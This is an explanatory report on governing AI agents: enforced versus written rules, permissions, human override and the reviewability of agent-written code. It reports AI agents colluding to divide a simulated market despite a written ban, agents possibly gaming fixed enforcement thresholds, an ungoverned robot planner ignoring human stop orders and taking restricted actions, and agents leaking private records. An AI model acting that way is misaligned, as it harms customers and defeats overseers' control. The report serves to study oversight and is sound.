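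The agents stuck to some refusals, such as declining to help forge emails, and resisted some attempts at manipulation. Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples of failure and didn't try to estimate how often failures happen. They also didn't run a second set of agents with tighter permissions. An email tool restricted to the owner would fairly clearly have kept the 124 records private, regardless of the model's output. But it would take a comparison to measure how much a full set of limits would have reduced the other failures and how much useful work it would have prevented.

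### Written and enforced rules in a simulated market

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compared agents under no rules, written rules and enforced rules. Two agents each ran a firm in a simulated market. Both firms could make the same two products, and in each round they chose how much of each to produce. The price of a product fell as their combined output, *Q*, rose:

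*P* = α − *Q*/β

The rule concerned collusion, in which firms avoid competing so they can charge more. The danger is easiest to see with the numbers from an earlier study by Lin and colleagues, which this study was designed to replicate. In the earlier study, α was 100 and β was 2. Suppose each firm can make one product for 40 per unit and the other for 50, and a different product is cheaper for each firm.

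If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other. Both products sell for about 63, and each firm makes a profit of about 1,444 per round. If each firm instead leaves its costlier product to its rival, it makes 60 units of the other, the price rises to 70 and its profit rises to 1,800, while customers pay more for fewer units. The agents can reach this arrangement without exchanging messages, because each can see what the other produced in earlier rounds.

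With no rules, the agents tried to maximise profit. Under written rules, their prompts also contained a fixed text forbidding collusion and market division. Under enforced rules, a separate program checked the firms' output against set thresholds. It first warned a firm, then fined it 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and could finally suspend it from the market. Every round, the agents received a notice of their current status and how to recover from a penalty.

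Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition under which a purely self-interested firm should stop colluding:

*pS* ≥ Δπ

Here *p* is the probability of a penalty, *S* is its expected cost and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the example, colluding earns an extra 356 per round, and a 35% fine on 1,800 costs 630. In a single round, the fine deters collusion if the firm expects to be fined at least 56% of the time.

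The study used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six pairings, three with the same model on both sides and three mixed. Each pairing had 15 runs under each set of rules, for a total of 90 runs per set of rules. The researchers graded collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), based on how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product.

| | No rules | Written rules | Enforced rules |
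|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs graded 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs graded 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Enforcement lowered the average grade in all six pairings. The written rules had no consistent effect. With them, the average grade fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast played itself but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when GPT-5 Mini played itself. Each figure is an average of 15 runs, so some of that variation may be chance.

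This is good evidence that a written prohibition can fail when an agent's goal conflicts with it. The size of the enforcement effect is harder to interpret, because the program penalised firms for specialisation and dominance, the same measures that determined the grade. Agents that avoided the fines would improve their grades almost automatically, even if they had found another way to keep prices high. Total profit fell by 16%, which suggests a real change in the market, but some of that fall came from the fines themselves. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds.

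The notices may also have contributed. Agents under written rules saw the same text throughout, while those under enforced rules received new feedback every round. None of the three conditions provided the feedback without the penalties, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Most of the enforcement here worked through incentives. The program issued 427 fines and only 12 suspensions, and it never changed an agent's decision about how much to produce. By contrast, a payment system that refuses a $5,000 refund prevents it whatever the agent is trying to achieve. Fines also work only if the agent cares about money. Fining the shop's agent would accomplish nothing because it has no profits to lose.

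### What a governed robot gives up

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedGovBench*, tested enforced permissions more directly and measured their drawbacks. Their benchmark covers robots in simulated homes. In one example, a robot has to take a mug from the kitchen counter to the dining table, but another object hides the mug. The robot could look in a cabinet, but needs a supervisor's approval to open it. One planning system opens the cabinet anyway and finishes the job. Another asks first, receives approval 1.2 seconds later and also finishes. A benchmark that measured only task completion would rate the two systems equally.

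The experiment had 125 scenarios, 25 of each of five types. The most useful comparison is between two systems built on the same planner. One was designed only to complete its task. The other added a governance layer that checked permissions, looked for changes in conditions and software versions, limited how the robot recovered from errors, and kept a log. The governed system scored 0.94 on an overall governance scale from 0 to 1, and the plain one scored 0.58. The governed system completed 69.6% of its tasks, while the plain one completed 89.6%.

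Converting the published percentages into tasks shows where the difference arose.

| Type of scenario (25 of each) | Tasks completed without the layer | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted actions | 25 | 21 |
| Changing conditions, such as a failing sensor | 25 | 22 |
| Recovery from faults | 12 | 11 |
| Software upgrade during the task | 25 | 20 |
| Human override | 25 | 13 |
| Total | 112 | 87 |

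Nearly half of the drop in completed tasks came from the override scenarios, where a person told the robot to stop or to change what it was doing. The plain system didn't detect any of these orders and finished all 25 tasks. The governed one obeyed every order and finished 13. Finishing a task after a supervisor has said to stop doesn't really count as a success, so the 20-point gap overstates how much governance reduced useful work. Without the override scenarios, the plain system completed 87 of 100 tasks and the governed one 74.

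The remaining 13 tasks are more plausibly a loss due to governance, though this is still uncertain. In about a fifth of all scenarios, Qin and colleagues deliberately made it impossible to satisfy every requirement, for example by giving the robot two contradictory policies or letting a request for review time out. The governed system took the cautious course in these cases. An organisation might lose more or fewer tasks than this, depending on how clear its policies are and how quickly its reviewers respond.

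The governance scores need to be read more cautiously than the completion rates because they partly reflect whether a system has a governance layer, whose components closely match what the benchmark measures. A system that keeps no log scores zero for logging, however well it behaves. The accountability score, which covers logs and responses to human orders, made up about 40% of the gap between the two systems. The share of actions that were unauthorised is more informative. In the restricted-action scenarios, it was about 34% for the plain system and zero for the governed system.

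The comparison included two other systems without a governance layer. One wrote its own code to control the robot and scored 0.64. The other preferred actions that seemed likely to work and scored 0.72. It rarely took restricted actions because they often lay outside what it had supposedly learned to do. This was a coincidence rather than a result of governance, and it could change if the system learned a new skill.

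Qin and colleagues wrote the policies and decided which responses were correct, and they had already proposed governed robot designs of this kind. Both additional systems were simplified imitations of published designs. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has shown whether a high score predicts fewer problems after deployment. The experiment still shows that two systems can complete the same share of tasks while differing greatly in how often they break the rules, so both are worth measuring.

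### Warnings in a working system

In *Your Agent Has a Genome*, Deng (2026) studied DunCrew, an agent system in everyday use that runs on a user's own computer and does tasks such as programming, web searches and writing documents. Deng's add-on, Governor, labels each of the agent's steps as exploring, executing, planning or verifying. When the pattern looks unproductive, such as twelve exploring steps in a row, Governor adds a warning to the model's next prompt. Governor doesn't block any steps, and the model can ignore the warning.

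Deng compared 101 tasks recorded in the four days before Governor was introduced with 246 recorded in the days after. The success rate rose from 88.1% to 94.3%, and average usage fell from 275,000 to 154,000 tokens per task. Nobody changed the system's main instructions, tool definitions or skill templates during the eight-day study, so such changes can't explain the differences.

Deng acknowledges several other possible explanations. Users may have brought different tasks in the second period or learned to give better instructions, and other parts of the system may have improved. Easier tasks alone could explain both the higher success rate and the lower token use. The improvement could also be due to chance. With 12 failures before and 14 after, a rough 95% interval for it runs from about −1 to +13 percentage points.

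Tasks that triggered a warning had a 96.4% success rate, compared with 86.8% for later tasks that didn't. This is weak evidence that the warnings helped, because a task has to last long enough to trigger one. Deng reports that the tasks without warnings were mostly short and simple, and that the ones that failed did so in their first few steps. Deng also gives average task lengths of 22.2 steps before and 14.0 after, but 8.7 for all the tasks combined, which is impossible unless the paper counts steps in two different ways. Deng appears to be connected to DunCrew, whose name is in the paper's contact address.

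One of Governor's original rules treated long tasks as a sign of trouble. Deng switched it off after finding that tasks of more than 15 steps succeeded 97.4% of the time. If the rule had been able to end tasks, most of the tasks it ended would otherwise have succeeded. An organisation that enforces a limit therefore needs to check what the limit stops.

DunCrew with Governor isn't a governed deployment by the definition used here, because Governor's warnings are still only text in a prompt. The study also measured task success, and an agent can succeed at a task while reading files it had no reason to open. The study offers weak evidence that well-timed warnings make an agent more efficient, and almost none about safety.

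### Why real organisations are hard to compare

The market and robot studies were controlled experiments, in which researchers could run the same scenarios under different rules. No comparable experiments exist for whole organisations, and comparing raw incident counts at governed and ungoverned companies would be misleading.

A company that gives every agent its own identity probably also has a security team, tested backups and staff with time to review the agents' work. If it loses fewer databases, those other safeguards may be the reason. It may also give its agents different tasks. A cautious company might keep its agents away from payments, while another might install strict controls because its agents handle payments.

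Logging creates a bias in the opposite direction. A company that logs everything its agents do will find incidents that other companies miss, so better governance could make its record look worse.

A fairer test would take place inside one company, which could randomly assign similar tasks to agents with broad or narrow permissions, on systems where it can undo any damage. Reviewers who didn't know which agent had which permissions would count harmful actions, wrongly refused actions and finished tasks. The experiments with Progent and CaMeL come fairly close, since they ran the same simulated tasks with and without a security control. But each tested only one kind of enforcement against hidden instructions, and neither tested whether having a named person or a log helps.

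### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act applies its main duties only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job or loan applicants. The shop's refund agent would probably fall outside this category, even though it can pay out money.

Article 14 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months.

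These duties don't apply yet, because the EU postponed them days before they were due to begin for many systems in August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Both articles are in those sections. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the heavier-than-expected burden on companies to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. It also softens a duty that applies beyond high-risk systems. Organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, but they must take measures to help them learn.

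The Act's oversight rules cover three items on the checklist fairly directly: logs, a way to stop the system and people responsible for it. They don't explicitly require a separate identity for an agent, or permissions limited to its current task. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. Enforced limits may sometimes be the only convincing way to do that, but a provider has to conclude this from its own risk assessment.

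The Singapore government's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to assess the risks before deployment and to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data. It also recommends defining when a person must approve an action, and using technical controls throughout the agent's life. This is much closer to asking for enforced permissions, but the framework is voluntary.

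If the EU's oversight rules covered the shop, its owners could meet much of what they require by training a clerk, keeping the logs and installing a stop button, even if the agent's login could still issue a $5,000 refund. Singapore's framework recommends that they also limit what the login can do, but doesn't require it.

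## Whether smaller tasks keep an agent's work reviewable

A payment system that blocks a $5,000 refund limits how much money an agent can lose, but it doesn't check the quality of the agent's work. Suppose the kitchenware shop has a coding agent rebuild its online returns page and gives it access only to that project. The agent can't reach the shop's bank account, but it can still write a page that refunds customers the wrong amount, and somebody has to catch the error before the page goes live.

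A common remedy is to give agents bounded tasks, which have a fixed limit on size, running time or scope, in the hope of keeping each piece of work small enough for a person to check properly. Almost all the evidence comes from programming, where an agent usually submits its work as a pull request and a person reviews it before it is added to the project.

### What "reviewable" means

An agent's work is reviewable if a reviewer can find the faults that matter in the time available. The shop could measure this by planting ten faults in a change, each of which would pay someone the wrong amount, and giving its programmer an hour to find them. If the programmer finds nine, the detection rate is 90% for that programmer, those faults and an hour of review. It might be much lower with only ten minutes, or for someone who has never seen the code.

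Most studies of code review record whether the reviewer merged the change (accepted it into the project), how long that took or how many comments the reviewer left. They don't record the faults that everyone missed, because a project's history doesn't list them. A reviewer can miss a fault whether they merge the change within minutes or after a long discussion of its variable names.

### Ways to bound a task

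The most familiar limit, on the number of lines changed, is easy to enforce because an automatic check can reject any pull request over 400 lines. But it treats all lines alike. A single line that raises the refund limit from $50 to $5,000 needs more careful thought than renaming a variable in 300 places, which takes minutes to check.

A limit on files touched better reflects how many parts of the system a reviewer has to keep in mind. It can also work as a permission. If the task is to change the returns page, a sandbox can block edits to the payment code.

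The harness can also stop an agent after a fixed running time or number of tool calls. Both limits keep an agent from going wrong for long before someone looks, but they don't control how much that person has to read. A faster model writes more code in half an hour, and an agent may spend 200 tool calls reading files and then change one line. Such limits can also end useful work, as a 15-step limit would have done in Deng's study of DunCrew.

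Approving a plan first limits the scope of a task, and Claude Code users reject 39% of plans. But a short plan like "rebuild the returns page" could lead to thousands of lines of code, and the reviewer still has to check whether the code does what the plan described.

### The arithmetic of splitting

Suppose, for illustration, that the new returns page comes to 6,000 changed lines and the shop's programmer can carefully read 300 lines an hour, so reading all of it takes 20 hours. If the agent instead delivers the work as thirty changes of 200 lines, each takes 40 minutes to read, but the total is still 20 hours.

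Splitting also adds a cost. For every change, the programmer has to open it, recall what it is for and record a decision. If *L* is the total number of lines, *r* the reading speed, *n* the number of changes and *c* the fixed cost of each, the total time is

*T* = *L*/*r* + *n* · *c*

With a fixed cost of ten minutes per change, the same 6,000 lines take longer to review the more finely the agent divides them.

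| Number of changes | Lines in each | Reading | Fixed costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 20 h | 10 min | 20 h 10 min |
| 10 | 600 | 20 h | 1 h 40 min | 21 h 40 min |
| 30 | 200 | 20 h | 5 h | 25 h |
| 60 | 100 | 20 h | 10 h | 30 h |

Splitting the work into thirty changes could be worth the extra five hours. The programmer can review 200 lines in one sitting and come back fresh for the next piece. If the third piece rests on a bad design, the programmer can reject it before the agent builds the other 27 on top of it, which would reduce the total time. But thirty changes need thirty approvals, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts than at the start.

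A size limit on each change also doesn't limit how many changes arrive. If the programmer has two hours a day for review and each 200-line change takes 50 minutes, they can review 480 lines a day. An agent that writes 1,000 lines a day in small changes adds 520 lines to the backlog every day. After 20 working days, 10,400 lines are waiting, which is nearly 22 more days of review. To keep up, the programmer would have to read 500 lines an hour, about twice the careful speed. A cap on the number of unreviewed changes would limit the backlog, because the agent would have to wait for the programmer.

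### Evidence from human-written code

The usual advice to review 200 to 400 lines at a time goes back to a 2006 study by SmartBear, a company that sold code review software. The study covered about 2,500 reviews at the network equipment maker Cisco and found that reviewers reported fewer faults per thousand lines as changes got larger. SmartBear also advised against reading faster than about 500 lines an hour. But the study counted only the faults reviewers reported, and nobody knew how many the code contained. Reviewers may report few faults in a large change full of renamed variables because there are few to find.

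An experiment avoids this problem by planting the defects. In *Working Memory, Code Ordering and Code Review Performance*, Baum and colleagues (2019) had 50 people, mostly professional developers, review one small and two large changes to a text editor they had never worked on. The lines per hour in the table are calculated from the published averages.

| | Small change | Large change A | Large change B |
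|---|---|---|---|
| Lines shown | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Files | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Faults in it | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Share found | 59% | 35% | 35% |
| Average time | 8.5 min | 23.9 min | 26.9 min |
| Lines per hour | about 220 | about 1,230 | about 520 |

Some faults are harder to spot than others, so the researchers also compared how often participants found the same type of fault in different changes. In this type, a call passed two values in the wrong order. Participants found it 76% of the time in the small change. Of the 25 people who reviewed change A before change B, 36% found the first of change A's two faults of this type. Ten of them caught the fault in the small change but missed it in the large one, and none did the reverse.

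This is the best evidence that size itself matters, though people always saw the small change first and may have been tired by the time they reached the larger ones. Tiredness probably explains little of the result, because the gap was about the same whether change A came second or third. The researchers couldn't tell whether the larger changes overloaded people or just made them less willing to try.

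The reading speeds suggest that effort was a large part of it. At the pace people used for the small change, change A would have taken about two and a quarter hours, but they spent only 24 minutes on it. Time spent was also the strongest predictor of how many faults a person found. A team that splits a change into small pieces may gain little if it rushes through them. Reading every piece at the slower pace may help it find more faults, but the review will take much longer.

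di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, tested splitting directly. They randomly assigned 28 developers and students to review either one pull request of about 100 lines or the same code as two pull requests, one for a new feature and one for a reorganisation of existing code. The code had three planted faults. The 14 people with the single change found 20 faults between them, out of a possible 42, and the 14 with the split version found 17. That difference could easily be chance. Review time was about the same. The clearest benefit of splitting was fewer false alarms, one compared with six.

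A hundred lines is well within the 400-line rule, so the experiment mostly tested whether separating two purposes helps. It doesn't show what would happen if someone divided 6,000 lines into thirty pieces. With so few people, it could also have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

Project histories cover far more code but measure faults less directly. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 merged pull requests from 182 projects, all of which changed at least two files. It counted a file as having a missed fault if the next pull request to change that file included a bug fix to it. The rate of missed faults was over 60% for pull requests that changed two or three files, 35.1% for those that changed ten, and over 59% for those that changed more than twenty.

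The figures cast doubt on the idea that the smallest change is always the safest, but they don't establish that ten files is the ideal size. The overall association was weak. The method identified bug fixes by words such as "fix" and "error" in the programmers' notes and counted 57% of all files as faulty, so it probably included a lot of ordinary follow-up work. Small changes may also be more common in code that already had problems.

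The same study has firmer evidence on reviewers' attention. Each additional file in a pull request reduced any given file's odds of receiving a comment by about 8.7%, so going from two files to ten roughly halves those odds. Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 106 participants were 64% more likely to find a fault in the first file on the list than in the last. A shorter list would presumably leave fewer files near the end, where reviewers miss more faults.

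Reviewers miss many faults in code changes of any size. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites an older study of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in changes that reviewers approved. Even in Baum and colleagues' 31-line change, people missed about 40% of the faults.

### Agent-written pull requests

Most research on agents' pull requests uses AIDev, a public dataset of over 900,000 pull requests from five coding agents. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) analysed the 33,596 submitted to more popular projects. Of these, 71.5% had been merged, 21.6% had been closed without merging and the rest were still open. Larger changes, measured by lines changed and files modified, were less likely to be merged, even after adjusting for which agent wrote them and whether anyone had reviewed them.

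An analysis by Destefanis and colleagues, described in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), also found that larger pull requests were merged less often for every agent. *Why do you fail me, Mr. Bot?*, a course report by University of Waterloo students Ahmed, Waheed and Souati, found that smaller and more focused pull requests succeeded more often.

This shows that people accept small changes more readily, but it doesn't show why. Agents may make more mistakes on larger tasks, and careful reviewers may catch them. Or reviewers may reject large changes because they don't have time to read them. In that case, a low merge rate for large changes would protect the project, but a high merge rate for small ones might mean only that people approve them without reading closely. OpenAI's Codex had 82.6% of its pull requests merged, and half of the decisions on its pull requests took less than an hour.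 Reviewers may have checked these changes well because they were easy, or may not have read them closely.

The reasons pull requests are rejected make merging an even worse measure of whether reviewers found faults. Ahmed and colleagues had two AI models classify 7,646 unsuccessful pull requests from agents. Reviewers' objections to the quality or correctness of the code accounted for 158 of them, or 2%, while failed automatic tests and builds accounted for 2,038. The most common label was low priority, at 2,622, and neither model could find a clear reason for another 2,251. The two models agreed only 44.7% of the time, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. But a project's history often doesn't record why a change failed. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites a separate study in which people closed most rejected agent pull requests without commenting on any specific line.

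Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varied the size of an agent's task and counted the faults reviewers missed. In such an experiment, an agent could do the same job once as a single change and once as ten smaller ones. Researchers could then plant the same faults in both versions, randomly assign reviewers to a version, and give them all the same total time. Baum and colleagues' results make it likely that reviewers would miss more faults in the single change if they rushed. But those results come from human-written code, and agents may make different kinds of mistakes.

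### The dispute over small changes

The 2025 report from DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software teams, lists working in small batches among seven practices that increase the benefits of AI. It draws on nearly 5,000 survey responses about how well teams and products were doing. This is reasonable evidence that teams working in small batches do better with AI, but the survey didn't measure what their reviewers missed.

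Sceptics point out that small changes don't seem to get reviewed any faster. In *Does PR size actually matter?*, Tim Gilboy of Sourcery, which sells an AI code reviewer, looked at a year of pull requests from 233 popular open-source projects and found almost no correlation between a change's size and how quickly people reviewed it. *DeputyDev* (2025) describes a company's trial of an AI review assistant and reports correlations of only 0.095, 0.004 and 0.052 between lines changed and review time in the trial's three groups, where 1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none.

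These results don't show that large changes are reviewed carefully. If reviewers take as long over 5,000 lines as over 50, they must be giving each line of the larger change less attention, unless most of the recorded time is waiting. Gilboy makes a similar argument and suspects that people skim very large changes or read only parts of them. Neither analysis measured faults, so a fast review of a large change could be efficient or careless.

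Rootly, which sells software for managing technical incidents, has dropped a rule that for two years required its programmers to divide work into pieces of at most a few hundred lines. InfoQ's *Rootly Drops Small PR Rule as Agentic AI Changes Code Review Economics* reports that the rule worked less well once agents wrote most of the code. An agent tends to produce a complete feature at once, from the database to the buttons on the screen. When Rootly made agents divide their output into a series of pull requests, each building on the last, comments on one often depended on decisions in another, so reviewers had to keep several open in different tabs.

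Rootly now judges a change by its blast radius, with an AI reviewer assessing what users would notice if the change had a bug. Each significant feature goes live behind a feature flag, a switch that can turn it off without removing the code. The company turns the feature on for its own staff, then for a handful of customers, then for 10% of customers, and finally for everyone. Every pull request must also include instructions for undoing the change. The person who gave the agent the task has to write the reasons for the change, because the agent doesn't have that context.

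This would suit much of the shop's returns page. If the new page overpays people, and only 10% of customers can see it, the shop loses a tenth as much before someone switches it off. But a flag controls only the code behind it. Rootly's own example of an agent's mistake is a database change that deletes a column another program still uses. That deletion takes effect even if the new feature is off, and turning the feature off doesn't restore the data. Limiting blast radius therefore works best for changes that people can reverse, and irreversible changes still need careful review beforehand.

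Assembled, which makes customer support software, kept splitting work into small changes, and reviews backed up, as expected from the arithmetic. John Wang, a co-founder, reports in *Code review bottlenecks* (2026) that the median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours in December 2025 to over 16 in May 2026. Engineers sensibly divided big features into pieces, but this regularly produced stacks of 20 pull requests for one project. The average pull request also became 2.5 times as large, which Wang attributes to agents writing more code than a person would for the same change. In the open-source projects covered by *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), however, agents' pull requests changed negligibly fewer lines than people's.

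Assembled responded by letting AI approve low-risk changes. Two models from different companies review each change separately, and a third step applies Assembled's policy, which excludes changes of 1,000 lines or more and anything that affects logins, billing or permissions. Automatic approvals grew to 43% of merges within three weeks of the full launch. The number of merged pull requests rose to 2.4 times what it was before the company used agents. The number over 600 lines, most of which still went to human reviewers, rose to 3.5 times its earlier level. Wang thinks reviewers could concentrate on these larger pull requests once the small ones stopped interrupting them.

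The number of bugs reported each week fell by 27%, and the share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed at 0.8%. Wang cautions that the period was too short to be conclusive and that this wasn't a randomised trial. There were 2.4 times as many changes, so there were also 2.4 times as many reversals. These figures exclude faults that nobody has noticed yet.

The two companies disagree about size, but both solved the problem of volume by having people read less. Small changes helped at Assembled partly because they were sorted so that people could spend their time on the risky ones, which depends on the policy classifying risk correctly. Engineers also began dividing large changes into smaller ones that were more likely to qualify for automatic approval. Wang welcomes this because it made the changes cleaner, but it could also mean that nobody reads a large change as a whole, because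 each part was small enough to be approved automatically.

### Faults between the pieces

Suppose the shop's agent delivers the returns page as a series of small changes. One makes the order database store prices in cents, so the cracked teapot's price is recorded as 3800 instead of 38. Another, written as a separate task, reads the price from the database and refunds that many dollars. Each change looks reasonable when reviewed alone, because the first avoids rounding errors and the second refunds exactly the price on record, but together they give the customer $3,800 for a $38 teapot.

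Splitting the work removed the easiest opportunity to notice this mistake, though it didn't cause it. A single pull request would at least have shown both parts to one person. Rootly calls its agents' typical faults "context bugs", meaning the code works but is applied to the wrong thing. A reviewer who sees only a small piece has little context for catching them.

Keeping everything together doesn't solve the problem either. Some faults in Baum and colleagues' changes were impossible or much harder to find without combining knowledge of different parts of the code. In change B, people found about 21% of these faults and about 41% of the others. In change A, they found 35% of both kinds. People with better working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, tended to find more of the faults that required combining knowledge, but were no better at finding the rest. Someone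 reviewing a large change can see both parts of such a fault, but may have forgotten the first by the time they reach the second.

It therefore makes sense to divide the work by how the code is connected rather than by line count. The change to the database and the page that reads from it belong in one task, even if that takes 500 lines, while new wording for the confirmation email can be separate. The reviewer also needs to check the finished whole, but can do so without rereading all 6,000 lines, for instance by making a test return for $38 and looking at what the payment system receives. In this example, limiting refunds to what the customer paid would also help, because the payment system would block the $3,800 refund even if every reviewer missed the mistake.

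### Work too large to read

Agents can now attempt tasks whose results few organisations have time to read in full. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. People read code no faster than before, while the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

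A 27-hour task would take a skilled person more than three working days. The model fails at half of the tasks of that length, so a person or an automated check has to tell the successes from the failures. People already seem to be less involved in agents' complex tasks than in their simple ones, according to Anthropic's figures.

Everyday tasks may be much shorter than forecasts based on METR's results suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares those forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based estimates of task length were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This gap is a good reason not to assume that an agent can work alone for three days on a messy project. But an agent that does many short tasks can still produce far more work than a person can review.

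In some fields, a computer can check the result instead. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. At 300 lines an hour, one person would need about 57,000 hours to read it, or 28 years of full-time work. One independent checking program accepted the complete proof in less than 28 minutes, according to a log that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, posted in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

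The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematics library, certified the proof as correct. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four conditions that the proof met.

1. The statement of the hypothesis was right. It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
2. Alpöge's code compiled without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
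3. The code proved that statement and not a similar one. Two separate tools compared the theorem it proved with Mathlib's version.
4. The proof was valid. Several checking programs accepted it, including some that outside contributors had written in other programming languages.

People had to read only the statement, which is tiny compared with the proof. Dividing the proof into smaller tasks wouldn't have changed its reliability, because the programs checked every line however long the proof was. The programs also worked on an exported copy that couldn't run code from the original files, so malicious code in the proof couldn't have interfered with the result. This is much like enforcing a permission outside the model, because the check doesn't depend on the good behaviour of whatever produced the work.

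For ordinary software, the condition about the statement is the hardest to meet. Mathematicians had agreed on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis for over a century, but the shop has no complete statement of what a returns page should do. It can write down some of the rules, such as that a refund must never exceed the price paid, an order must not be refunded twice, and the money must go back to the original card. Automatic tests can check these rules on many sample orders, and the programmer might then need to read only 300 lines of tests, which would take one hour instead of 20. If the agent wrote the tests, reading them is essential, because an agent that misunderstood the rule about cents could make the same mistake in the test.

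Tests cover only the cases someone thought of, so they offer much less certainty than a proof. They can still replace the most tedious part of the review, and they save more reading when the change is larger. A team with good tests, gradual release and limits in the payment system can reasonably let an agent make larger changes than a team that relies on one tired programmer's review.

Some work is hard for a computer to check. For its update, METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff scored the designs themselves and judged none of them useful. The shop's page has the same problem on a smaller scale. A program can confirm that the refund for the teapot is $38, but a person has to read the returns policy to judge whether it is fair and whether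 a customer would understand it. The policy might be 40 lines long, and the programmer will read it more carefully if the other 5,960 lines aren't submitted for review with it.
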